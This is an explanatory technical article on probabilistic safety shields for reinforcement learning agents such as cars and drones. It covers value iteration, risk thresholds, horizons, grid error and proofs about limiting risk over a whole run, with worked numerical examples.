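# Probabilistic safety shields for learned policies, and why they scale poorly to many interacting agents

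## What a probabilistic safety shield does

A probabilistic safety shield is a software layer between a learned controller and the world. It calculates the chance that each action the controller might take will lead to an accident, and blocks any action for which that chance is too high. The technique belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a drone or a car's driving software, learns by trial and error to collect more numerical reward over time. Training produces a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. The policy is often a neural network, and its designers usually cannot tell from the network what the agent will do in a situation that training never covered.

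*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), sorts methods for making reinforcement learning agents safe into three groups. Some change the reward, some add a second quantity that training has to keep low, and some block unsafe actions while the agent runs. Shields belong to the third group, and the case for them starts with the problems with relying on the reward for safety.

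### Penalties put a price on accidents

The obvious way to train a car not to crash is to reduce its reward when it does. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes a common form of this penalty, a negative number that the designer sets by hand. Some designs make the penalty larger for faster impacts. The vehicle safety standards give little help in choosing it, because none defines safety in a form that a designer could turn into a reward.

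Training maximises the average total reward, so the agent will still take a penalised action if the gain is large enough. The reward function in *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and takes away 10 for hitting another vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On those terms alone, a car that never sets off scores zero, and a car that always either arrives or hits another vehicle averages more than zero as long as it crashes on fewer than five trips in seven. The full function also has terms for speed, progress and smoothness, which move this break-even point but don't remove it.

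Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison systematically in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They estimated how many crashes each of nine published reward functions for driving would allow. Even the strictest would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 has.

Raising the penalty for unsafe actions works only up to a point. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to visit marked regions of a small grid without hitting walls or lingering on bombs. With large penalties for unsafe actions, the robot never reached the score it reached with ordinary ones. They also trained a simulated car to drive round a block, with a penalty for every crash into a wall, and the car was still crashing when training ended. Some unsafe actions are unavoidable, since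 an agent that learns from penalties has to incur a few of them first.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) compares "greedy" agents, which disregard safety, with "timid" ones trained on modified rewards that favour safe choices. It uses four small simulated tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone deliveries. In the larger delivery task, the probability of ending in a bad state was 91.2% for the greedy agent and 1.6% for the timid one. In the corridor, it was 12.5% for both. Changing the reward can evidently lower risk a great deal, but it gives the designer no guaranteed limit on the risk before the finished policy is measured.

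### A model of the world and a rule about it

A shield requires a model of what may happen next and a rule that separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, neither of which a reward function supplies.

The usual model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for every state and action, the probability of moving to each possible next state. One example is a left turn at a junction without traffic lights, used in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019). The turning car is the shielded agent, whose actions the shield can block. One other car and one pedestrian are the participants, the agents it must avoid hitting. A state records the position and speed of all three. The actions include braking, creeping forward and accelerating into the turn. The probabilities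 cover whatever the shielded agent does not control, such as whether the pedestrian steps off the kerb. They can also cover road users who are not there yet. In the paper's model, an absent car or pedestrian appears with probability 0.7.

The safety rule then has the form "never reach a bad state", where the bad states are those in which the turning car has hit somebody. Bouton and colleagues' rule forbids a collision until the car is 20 metres past the junction. Rules of this type can also refer to the past. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A designer handles this by adding a counter to the state, so that the rule again only requires avoiding certain states. The rule leaves travel time and comfort to the reward, and the shield's model can drop every feature that doesn't affect collisions, which often makes it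 far smaller than a model of the whole task.

Suppose the pedestrian is standing at the kerb (the numbers here are invented). If the car accelerates, there is a 2% chance that the pedestrian steps out, and in one in ten of those cases even the hardest braking comes too late. Accelerating therefore carries a 0.2% risk of a collision, assuming the car acts as safely as possible afterwards. If the car creeps forward, only a sudden sprint by the pedestrian could cause a collision, and the risk is one in 100,000. If it waits, the car behind might still run into it, with a risk of one in a million.

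### Where the shield intervenes

Without a shield, the policy receives the current state and picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and the loop repeats. Alshiekh and colleagues described two places in this loop where a shield can go.

In pre-shielding, the shield receives the state before the policy does, removes the actions that fail its test, and passes the policy a list of the rest. At the junction, the list might be "creep, wait". The final choice stays with the learned policy, which has more information than the shield about how to reach the destination. Pre-shielding is simple to add to several standard training algorithms because they have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions, but it can be difficult to add to algorithms without such a version.

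In post-shielding, the policy first picks an action, such as "accelerate". The shield tests only that action and either lets it through or executes another one instead. This works even with a policy trained without a shield. Koenighofer and colleagues describe two drawbacks of post-shielding during training. Replacing actions slows exploration, and it obscures the connection between the agent's choice and the reward it received. One remedy is to credit the reward to the action the shield executed. Another is to have the agent submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked one that passes. In one of the grid experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, only the agent that submitted three ranked actions, and received no penalty when the shield corrected it, found the best route.

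An agent trained behind a replacing shield may never learn to avoid dangerous actions, because choosing them never has bad consequences. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training. They find no guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions, even when they punish the agent for each corrected action.

Pre-shields and post-shields need the same underlying test, and the hard part is deciding what that test should be. Heck and colleagues show how to turn one kind of shield into the other. A pre-shield lists exactly the choices that the corresponding post-shield would leave alone.

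### The all-or-nothing shield

Alshiekh and colleagues' shield treats the environment as an opponent in a game. It allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state forever afterwards, whatever the opponent does. They compute which actions are allowed in every state before the agent starts to run.

The test is useful mainly because it accounts for what could happen later. A car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, so the shield must rule out states that look harmless but where braking would no longer help. Another example is a 100-litre water tank whose valve lets in up to two litres a second and must stay open for at least three seconds at a time. The shield forbids opening the valve once the level is above 93 litres.

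Alshiekh and colleagues proved two properties of this design. First, the agent never breaks the rule, during or after training, as long as the model covers everything that can happen in the world. Second, the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only when some course of events that the model permits would then make a violation unavoidable. In the experiment with the car and the block, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, helped by the fact that walls were the only hazards. In the grid experiment, the moving opponent circled the centre.

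Pedestrians move unpredictably, and the all-or-nothing test treats a one-in-a-million risk of harm the same as a certainty. At the junction it blocks accelerating, which seems right, but it also blocks creeping and waiting, so no allowed action is left. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that when outcomes are random, there may be no policy that guarantees harm never happens.

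Even when some policy avoids the bad states with certainty, the shield can be very restrictive. Heck and colleagues measured the share of an agent's choices that an all-or-nothing shield allowed on four tasks where such a policy exists. The share ranged from 2% for the greedy and timid agents in the slippery corridor to almost 99% for the timid agent in the larger drone task. The share depends on how much of the task lies near danger and how often the policy takes the agent there.

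### Tolerating some risk

A probabilistic shield allows actions with a small enough probability of violating the safety requirement, rather than requiring that violations never happen. Jansen and colleagues suggest limiting an autonomous taxi's probability of colliding with other cars to 0.5%. Bouton and colleagues required a probability of at least 0.9999 of completing the left turn without a collision. With the invented numbers above, a threshold of 0.9999 would block accelerating but allow creeping and waiting. The designer can set the threshold in absolute terms or relative to the safest available action. If no action meets an absolute threshold, the shield executes a fallback action, usually the safest one available.

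The tolerated probability has to refer to a limited period. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that an event with even a tiny chance of happening at any moment will eventually happen, so a probabilistic rule without a time limit would be almost as strict as one that forbids the event entirely. Most designs therefore compute risk over a horizon, a fixed number of future steps, which might correspond to the length of a mission, the life of a battery or the duration of an emergency procedure.

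A demonstration in the same survey gives some idea of how tolerating some risk helps. A simulated drone had to deliver a package among buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. Koenighofer and colleagues trained it without a shield and with shields that tolerated a risk of 0, 0.03 or 0.05 over the next 20 steps.

| Shield | Route the drone learned |
|---|---|
| None | The shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building |
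| Tolerated risk 0.03 or 0.05 | Between the buildings, slightly further from the walls |
| Tolerated risk 0 | All the way round the building |

Stricter shields led to fewer collisions during training, but the drones allowed to take some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed none. The experiment used one small grid built to illustrate the method, and a different layout could easily change this tradeoff. Still, it shows that tolerating a little risk can open a usable route where a drone would otherwise have to take a detour.

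These probabilities are only as accurate as the model they come from. A shield can keep a car out of every state labelled "collision" and still fail to prevent a crash if the car's camera system misidentifies a cyclist as a signpost. If the model's probability of a pedestrian stepping into the road is too low, the shield will allow turns it should block.

Tolerating risk also creates a problem that the all-or-nothing shield does not have. Any sequence of perfectly safe actions is itself safe, but small risks accumulate. A car that takes an independent risk of one in 1,000 at each of 1,000 steps has a 63% chance of crashing. Risks also accumulate over participants. If each of ten pedestrians poses an independent risk of 1%, the chance of hitting at least one is nearly 10%. A shield that tests one action or one pedestrian at a time compares each individual risk with its threshold, but not the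 accumulated risk.

A single model of all the road users grows too fast as participants are added. If each road user can be in 1,000 combinations of position and speed, a model of the car and one pedestrian has a million states, and a model of the car and four participants has 10<sup>15</sup>. Jansen and colleagues therefore compute the risk from each participant separately, then combine the results.

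## Computing a shield on a grid of states

The simplest case has one shielded agent and one participant. The designer describes how the participant moves, divides positions and speeds into a finite grid, and computes the safety probability of every action in every grid state. An action's safety probability is the highest probability of staying safe that any behaviour can achieve after that action. The designer stores the results in a table, and the shield looks them up while the agent runs.

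### Modelling the participant

Some designers write the participant's behaviour by hand. In the left-turn model of *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, the pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, plus a random −1, 0 or 1 m/s. The other car yields to crossing pedestrians, gives way when it turns left, and otherwise follows a standard formula for keeping its distance, with a random −1, 0 or 1 m/s² added to its acceleration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) extends this work and draws the added acceleration from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 m/s². These numbers are assumptions about how people walk and drive, so the model has to be conservative.

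The alternative is to watch participants and count their moves. Jansen and colleagues did this for Pac-Man, a game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They divided the maze into zones around each ghost, such as "near and to the north", and assumed that a ghost's next move depends only on its own position and the player's zone. The probability that the ghost takes a given exit is then a simple fraction:

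number of times the ghost took that exit ÷ number of times it moved from that position with the player in that zone

Zones reduce the number of observations the model needs. They also allow a model learned in small mazes to work in larger ones.

In an invented example, a ghost at a junction with three exits makes 200 moves while the player is in one particular zone. It goes north 150 times, east 50 times and west never, so the estimated probabilities are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The zero is dangerous because the shield will treat the western corridor as perfectly safe. If the designer knows that the western exit exists, one remedy is to add a few imaginary observations of every possible move. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses settings for one of its estimators that would add nine such observations per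 exit, giving the western exit a probability of 9/227, or about 4%.

Another remedy replaces each estimate with a range. If none of 200 observed moves went west, a standard 95% confidence interval for the probability of going west is 0 to 1.8%. If none of 10,000 did, it is 0 to 0.04%. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that assumes the most dangerous probabilities within these ranges. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compares a shield of this kind with one built on plain estimates, using between 10 and 20,000 observations for each state and action. The shield built on plain estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of observations was small or moderate. The cautious shield met it, although with very few observations the ranges were sometimes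 too wide to build any shield that satisfied the requirement. The team measured safety on batches of only 15 runs, enough to reveal large failures but not small ones.

More data doesn't help if the participant's behaviour depends on something the model leaves out. In the Pac-Man model, for example, a ghost that has chased the player for ten moves behaves exactly like one that has just turned round.

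### Dividing the road into a grid

Unlike a maze, a road doesn't have a finite number of positions, so the left-turn model places them on a grid. Positions are 2 metres apart, and speeds are 2 m/s apart for vehicles and 1 m/s apart for pedestrians. Each road user's state also includes its lane and route. This gives 204 states for the shielded car, 145 for the pedestrian and 793 for the other car, which can take any of four routes.

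A model of the shielded car and the pedestrian therefore has 204 × 145 = 29,580 states. The car has four actions: brake hard at 4 m/s², brake moderately at 2 m/s², hold its speed, or accelerate at 2 m/s². The table for this pair holds 118,320 probabilities, which fit in about a megabyte of memory.

### Value iteration

Value iteration fills in the table by repeatedly working backwards from the outcomes. Write P<sub>k</sub>(s, a) for the estimated safety probability of action a in state s after k rounds. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, the estimate starts at 1 for goal states, in which the car has completed its turn, and at 0 for all others. Each round then applies this update:

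P<sub>k+1</sub>(s, a) = Σ<sub>s′</sub> Pr(s′ | s, a) × max<sub>a′</sub> P<sub>k</sub>(s′, a′)

The update multiplies the value of the best action in each state s′ that the action could lead to by the probability of reaching s′, then adds up these products. Goal states keep the value 1, and collision states keep the value 0 because the run ends there.

A model with five states is small enough to work through by hand. The one used here simplifies the junction from the previous section, leaving out the car behind, and its numbers are again invented.

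- **Kerb:** the car has stopped before a crossing, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb.
- **Road:** the car has set off, and the pedestrian has stepped out.
- **Clear:** the pedestrian has walked away.
- **Goal:** the car is past the crossing.
- **Collision:** the car has hit the pedestrian.

In Kerb, accelerating leads to Goal with probability 0.98 and to Road with probability 0.02. Waiting leads to Clear half the time and otherwise leaves the car in Kerb. In Road, braking brings the car back to Kerb with probability 0.9 and ends in Collision with probability 0.1. Accelerating leads to Goal with probability 0.6 and to Collision with probability 0.4. In Clear, accelerating always leads to Goal, so Clear has value 1 from the first round on.

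| Round | Kerb: accelerate | Kerb: wait | Road: brake | Road: accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.99 | 0.882 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.99764 | 0.996 | 0.8928 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.99786 | 0.99882 | 0.89788 | 0.6 |
| Limit | 0.998 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

In round 1, the value of accelerating from Kerb is 0.98, because it counts only the cases that lead straight to Goal. Round 2 also counts the cases where the car enters Road and escapes by accelerating, so the value rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.992. By round 3, braking has become the better action in Road, and the value rises to 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.882 = 0.99764. It settles at 0.998, which means a 0.2% risk of collision.

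After three rounds accelerating still looks safer than waiting, and the order reverses only in the fourth, so a program that stopped too early would pick the wrong action as the safest. Whether stopping early overstates or understates the risk depends on what the program computes. In the left-turn model it computes the probability of success, which rises towards its limit, so stopping early makes every action look more dangerous than it is. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation. Ordinary value iteration also approaches this from below, so stopping early would understate the risk. The paper therefore uses variants of value iteration that give an upper bound on the risk, within a margin the designer chooses.

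Waiting has a value of 1 even though a car that waits forever never reaches the goal. The value is calculated for the best possible behaviour afterwards, which here is to wait until the pedestrian leaves and then drive on. A shield built on this table would let the car wait at every step, so the reward has to favour moving.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

Once the table is complete, the shield needs a rule for deciding which actions to allow. The left-turn model uses an absolute threshold λ. It allows action a in state s if

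P(s, a) > λ.

The car in Kerb may accelerate or wait when λ = 0.99, but may only wait when λ = 0.9999, the value used in the left-turn model.

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available instead. Let v(s, a) be the violation probability of an action, which is 1 minus its safety probability, and let v*(s) be the lowest violation probability in that state. Their relative threshold δ, a number between 0 and 1, allows action a if

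δ × v(s, a) ≤ v*(s).

For any δ above 0, an allowed action can be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. A higher δ is stricter. With δ = 0 every action passes, and with δ = 1 only the safest actions do. Jansen and colleagues chose a relative rule because even in states where every action is dangerous, one may be much less dangerous than the others.

In the five-state example the two rules disagree about almost everything:

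| State and action | Violation probability | Absolute rule, λ = 0.99 | Relative rule, δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerb: wait | 0 | Allows | Allows |
| Kerb: accelerate | 0.002 | Allows | Blocks |
| Road: brake | 0.1 | Blocks | Allows |
| Road: accelerate | 0.4 | Blocks | Allows |

The relative rule blocks an action with a 0.2% collision risk in Kerb but allows accelerating in Road, which has a 40% risk. The safest action in Road already has a 10% chance of a collision, and with δ = 0.2, the product 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 is below 0.1. Raising δ to 0.5 would block accelerating there, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is above 0.1.

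No positive δ would allow accelerating in Kerb. The safest action there has zero risk, so the condition becomes δ × v(s, a) ≤ 0, which is true only if v(s, a) is 0. The relative rule therefore allows only zero-risk actions in any state where one exists, which makes it as strict in those states as the all-or-nothing shield.

Small risks cause a similar problem even when none is zero. In the previous section's example, the risk was one in a million for waiting and one in 100,000 for creeping forward. Hardly anyone would object to either risk, but a relative shield would block creeping forward unless δ were 0.1 or lower.

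Limiting the difference between the two risks, rather than their ratio, avoids this. Heck and colleagues, who describe δ as hard to tune, also tested an additive shield of this type, in which a larger limit allows more actions. If an action may be at most 0.01 riskier than the safest one, the car can accelerate in Kerb but not in Road, which seems the most sensible outcome in this example.

All of these rules assume that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current step. Jansen and colleagues also consider an absolute threshold on the risk under the most dangerous later behaviour. Accelerating in Kerb would then have a risk of 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.8%, because the car would also accelerate in Road. Jansen and colleagues note that such a shield could be too restrictive and might leave some states with no allowed action.

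### Using the table at run time

At each step, the shield finds the current state in the table, reads the probability for each action and compares it with the threshold. Because the table holds probabilities rather than decisions to allow or block actions, the designer can change the threshold without recomputing them. In their experiments, Jansen and colleagues lowered δ to allow more actions when the agent stopped making progress, and restored it once progress resumed.

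With λ = 0.99, neither action passes in Road, so the shield executes the fallback action, braking. Bouton and colleagues combine the threshold and the fallback in one rule, under which the agent takes the passing action with the highest expected reward, or the safest action if none passes. In their 2026 work on learned models, Brorholt and colleagues leave the policy a little more choice by allowing any action whose safety probability is within 0.01 of the highest. For policies that pick actions at random, Heck and colleagues' fallback removes every action except the safest ones and scales up the probabilities of those that remain.

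The relative rule needs no fallback because the safest action always passes, but a shield with an absolute threshold may need one often. In Brorholt and colleagues' experiments, cautious shields that had not yet received any data relied mostly on the fallback, because every action seemed unsafe. The learned policy then has little influence, and the fallback does not guarantee any particular level of safety. In Road, for example, even the best action leads to a collision one time in ten.

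### Choosing the horizon

The left-turn model doesn't need a horizon, because a run ends when the car completes the turn or crashes. A game of Pac-Man can go on much longer. Jansen and colleagues look only 10 steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned behaviour model accumulate with every step.

A short horizon also saves computation. If the player and a ghost each move one square per step, a ghost more than 20 squares away can't catch the player within 10 steps, and the shield can ignore it. Value iteration for a fixed horizon starts every state at 1 except those that already break the rule. It then runs one round for each step in the horizon, so it needs no test for when to stop.

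A shield can't react to danger beyond its horizon. In the five-state example, a one-step shield would give accelerating in Kerb a safety probability of 1, because Road is not yet a collision. The 0.2% risk appears only with a horizon of two or more steps.

Brorholt and colleagues tested horizons from 6 to 200 steps on five small simulated tasks, with a tolerated risk of 5%. The "crossroads" task offers a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, both 100 steps long. The final policy had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe run with every horizon up to 75 steps, and no chance of one with horizons of 100 steps or more. The effect is unusually sharp because the designers built this task to show how risk can emerge long after the decision that causes it. In an aircraft-avoidance task, the chance of an unsafe run was 8.2% or 8.3% at every horizon.

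A longer horizon can also make a shield much stricter, because more future risk counts towards the same threshold. In a task where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the chance of an unsafe run from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.61 to 1.24. Designers therefore have to choose the threshold and the horizon together.

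### What the grid does to accuracy

A real car is almost never exactly at a grid point. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* handles this by interpolation, a weighted average in which closer grid points get more weight. A car at 5 metres travelling at 3 m/s is halfway between the grid points for 4 and 6 metres, and halfway between those for 2 and 4 m/s. Each of the four surrounding combinations of position and speed therefore gets a weight of one quarter. The pedestrian's position and speed usually have four surrounding combinations as well, so the shield averages 16 table entries for each action.

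This average can be far from the truth where safety changes suddenly. At 6 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 4.5 metres to stop. Suppose someone is standing still in the road ahead. Braking has a safety probability of 0 at the 4-metre grid point and 1 at the 6-metre point. The interpolated value is 0.5 at 5 metres, where the car would stop in time, and 0.2 at 4.4 metres, where it would not. With a threshold of 0.9999, braking would fail the test at almost any distance below 6 metres. The shield would therefore be too cautious in this case, treating the car as needing about 1.5 metres more to stop than it does.

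Interpolation can also overestimate safety. If all the surrounding grid points have a safety probability of 1, the interpolated value is 1 even if the states between them are less safe. A hazard that exists only in a narrow range of positions or speeds can fall between the grid points and go undetected.

The table's entries also contain errors, because most movements don't end exactly on a grid point. Suppose a pedestrian walks steadily at 1 m/s, and the model uses a 2-metre grid and one-second steps. After one second the pedestrian is halfway between two points, and a common solution is to assign half the probability to each. After four such steps, the model spreads the pedestrian's possible positions from 0 to 8 metres, with only a 37.5% chance of the correct 4 metres. This added randomness often makes the shield too cautious, but it can also understate the chance that the pedestrian will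 be directly in the car's path.

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* proposes to compensate for the grid's error with a stricter threshold. If the designer knows that no table value is wrong by more than ε, requiring a value above λ + ε guarantees that the true safety probability is above λ. With λ = 0.9999, ε has to be smaller than 0.0001, because otherwise the stricter threshold reaches 1 and no action can pass. The paper doesn't calculate whether its grid, which has 2-metre spacing, is that accurate. Its 0.9999 guarantee therefore applies to the grid model and hasn't been shown to hold for continuous traffic.

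Other grid methods account for the error by considering what could happen from every point in a cell. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) studied systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a ball that a player must keep bouncing by hitting it. For the ball, they divided heights and velocities into cells. For each cell and action, they listed every cell that the ball could reach from any point inside. They then marked a cell as unsafe if it contained a forbidden state, or if every action could lead from it to an unsafe cell, and repeated this until nothing changed. They proved that a strategy that is safe on these cells is also safe in the continuous system.

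This test labels each cell either safe or unsafe, so it produces no probabilities. The label depends on the worst point in the cell, so a coarse grid can be useless. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) reports that the bouncing ball needs quite a fine grid, because otherwise the method marks every cell as unsafe.

The proof also requires a complete list of reachable cells, which can be impossible to compute exactly. Brorholt and colleagues therefore simulated the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and recorded where it went. This can miss reachable cells, so the proof no longer applies to the resulting shield. They checked the shields by letting an agent choose actions at random for a million runs. With 900,000 cells, they found an unsafe run when they used two sample points per dimension and none when they used four.

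They also tried a program that computes a list guaranteed to include every reachable cell, and possibly some unreachable ones. The resulting shield is safe by construction. Computing it for a grid of 3.6 million cells took 41 hours, compared with 19 minutes for the sampling method with four points per dimension. On a coarser grid of 900,000 cells, the program could not establish that any safe strategy existed. The ball has only two continuous quantities, height and velocity, whereas a car and a pedestrian together have four, even when each keeps to a fixed path.

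A probabilistic shield would need similar limits on the error in its probabilities. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which covers agents with unreliable sensors, notes that methods for calculating such limits exist and that a shield could in principle include them. The paper doesn't develop this idea, and its guarantees apply only to its finite models. One of these models, of an aircraft keeping to a runway, has just 16 states: 15 combinations of five sideways positions and three headings, plus one state for failure.

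## What has been proved about thresholds over a whole run

The thresholds λ and δ apply to one action at a time. A delivery drone operator is more likely to want a limit, ν, on the probability of a crash over a whole run. Heck and colleagues proved that thresholds on single actions don't enforce such a limit. They also proved that a shield that does enforce it must, in some models, interfere with policies that were already within the limit.

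### How allowed risks add up

An agent that takes three risks of 10% in a row survives all of them with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so its chance of an accident is 27.1%.

Heck and colleagues use these numbers in a small model. Its actions are abstract, but they can be read as a drone flying a route in three stages. In each of the first two stages, the drone can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. In the third, it has only one option, which also carries a 10% risk. The lowest possible risk for the run is therefore 10%. One shortcut raises it to 19%, and two raise it to 27.1%. If ν is 0.2, the drone can take either shortcut but not both.

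An absolute threshold of λ = 0.8 does not keep the probability of a crash over the whole run below 0.2. At the first stage, the shortcut has a violation probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, assuming the drone takes the detour at the second stage, so the shield allows it. If the drone survives, the shield recalculates the risk from the second stage onward. The shortcut there also has a violation probability of 0.19, so the shield allows that too. A policy that always takes both shortcuts crashes in 27.1% of runs without the shield ever intervening. A relative threshold of δ = 0.5 also allows both shortcuts, since 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095 is below the 0.1 risk of the safest action.

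A shield with a relative threshold can let an agent exceed the limit in a single step. Suppose the limit ν is 0.1 and the threshold δ is 0.25, and the safest action in the first state has a 10% risk while another has a 20% risk. The shield allows the riskier action because 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 is below 0.1, so the agent can take twice the permitted risk with one choice. Heck and colleagues proved that such a model exists for every δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1. They also proved that a relative shield can block an action even when every policy is within the limit. This happens when one action has no risk and the other has a risk of exactly ν, because the shield blocks the second action.

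Koenighofer and colleagues knew of this weakness and accepted it. In their example, an agent stays within a 10% limit over four steps if it takes a certain risky action at most once. A standard probabilistic shield allows that action at every step, since the agent could still meet the limit by being careful from then on. Counting earlier risks would fix this, but they object that the shield would then block actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. Such shields also tend to be conservative and hard to compute. Banning the risky action works in their example, but in other models it can leave the agent with no allowed action even though safe policies exist. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also describes a shield that ignores past risk.

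If the limit is supposed to control how often accidents happen, it has to count past risks. An operator who sends out 1,000 drones with the same policy should expect about 271 crashes, when the limit was meant to keep the number to about 200. There is some reason to ignore past risks, since a drone that has survived the first shortcut is in no more danger than one that took the detour.

The simplest method is to give each step an equal share of the added risk the limit allows. In the three-stage example, 10 percentage points remain after the unavoidable 10%, so each of the two choices could add up to 5 points. This enforces the limit, but each shortcut can add as much as 9 points, so the shield would block both, even though taking one would stay within the limit. With hundreds of steps, each share would be so small that the shield would block almost every risky action.

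### Why no shield can have both properties

Heck and colleagues define a shield as any rule that takes the history of the run and the policy's proposed choice and returns the choice to execute. They want a shield to be safe, meaning that every policy stays within ν when the shield is on, and fully permissive, meaning that the shield never changes the choices of a policy that stays within ν without it.

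The all-or-nothing shield has both properties when ν is 0. But for any ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both.

The proof for ν = 0.5 uses a model that amounts to a coin toss. From the start, the agent goes to a left room or a right room with equal probability. Each room offers a safe action, which leads to the goal, and a fatal one, which leads to the bad state. These are the four policies that don't choose at random:

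| In the left room | In the right room | Violation probability | Within ν = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

When the policy that is fatal in both rooms reaches the left room and proposes the fatal action, the shield can respond in two ways.

- **It blocks the action.** The policy that is fatal only in the left room would have produced exactly the same history and the same proposal. The shield therefore blocks that policy too, although it is within the limit.
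- **It allows the action.** To keep the reckless policy within the limit, the shield must then block the fatal action in the right room. This interferes with the policy that is fatal only in the right room, which is also within the limit.

The argument also works for other limits if the first step can end the run. For ν = 0.1, the first step could lead directly to the bad state with probability 0.05, to the goal with probability 0.85, and to each room with probability 0.05. A policy that is fatal in one room then has a violation probability of exactly 0.1, and one that is fatal in both has a violation probability of 0.15.

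A policy's overall risk depends on everything it might do, including in rooms it never enters on this run, but the shield observes only one run. This limitation doesn't matter when ν = 0, because a single action with any risk, in a situation the policy can reach, puts the policy over the limit.

The theorem would not apply to a shield that could look up the policy's choices in both rooms beforehand. Such a shield could calculate the policy's overall risk and avoid overriding any safe policy. For a neural network in a large model, though, the shield would have to evaluate the network in every situation it might reach, and again each time training changed it.

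### Settling for weaker guarantees

Heck and colleagues instead propose shields that differ in how they treat the parts of the model that the current run has not visited.

Their optimistic shield works as if the policy would act as safely as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk of each choice so far, weighted by the probability of getting that far:

extra risk so far = Σ<sub>k</sub> Pr(reaching step k) × (v(s<sub>k</sub>, choice at step k) − v*(s<sub>k</sub>))

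Here v is the violation probability of a choice and v* is that of the safest choice. The shield lets the policy choose freely while this sum is at most ν − v*(s<sub>0</sub>), where s<sub>0</sub> is the starting state. After that it permits only the safest actions.

In the three-stage example, the allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.09 of it. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield correctly blocks it. The same rule fails in the coin-toss example. The fatal action in each room uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is exactly the allowance. No single run includes both actions, so the shield allows both and the violation probability is 1. The optimistic shield is fully permissive, but it can let the violation probability exceed the limit when the risk is spread over different branches.

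The pessimistic shield works as if the policy would act as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows a risky choice only once the choices on the current run guarantee that the limit will hold. In the three-stage example, it blocks the first shortcut but allows the second if the drone took the detour first. The shield is always safe, but in the coin-toss example it blocks the fatal action in both rooms.

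The optimistic and pessimistic shields can treat the same choice differently. Suppose the policy picks the shortcut or the detour with equal probability at the first stage. This choice adds 0.045 of extra risk, which is within the optimistic shield's allowance of 0.1, so that shield accepts it. The pessimistic shield requires the run to be 0.071 safer than the worst case. The choice makes the run only 0.0405 safer, so the pessimistic shield replaces it.

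Saturated shields, as Heck and colleagues call them, fall between the two. They are safe, but allowing any further policy would make them unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only in the left room, and another allows it only in the right room. A third allows it in either room as long as the policy picks it with a probability of at most one half. None of them is better than the others in general, so a designer has to decide which safe policies matter most. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't show how to compute one.

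### Building a shield from logs

The practical method approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and goes through a log of the agent's past runs. Each entry consists of a history and the choice the policy proposed at that point. For each entry, the program calculates the highest violation probability any policy could reach if the shield allowed this choice as well, and adds the choice to the shield only if that probability is at most ν.

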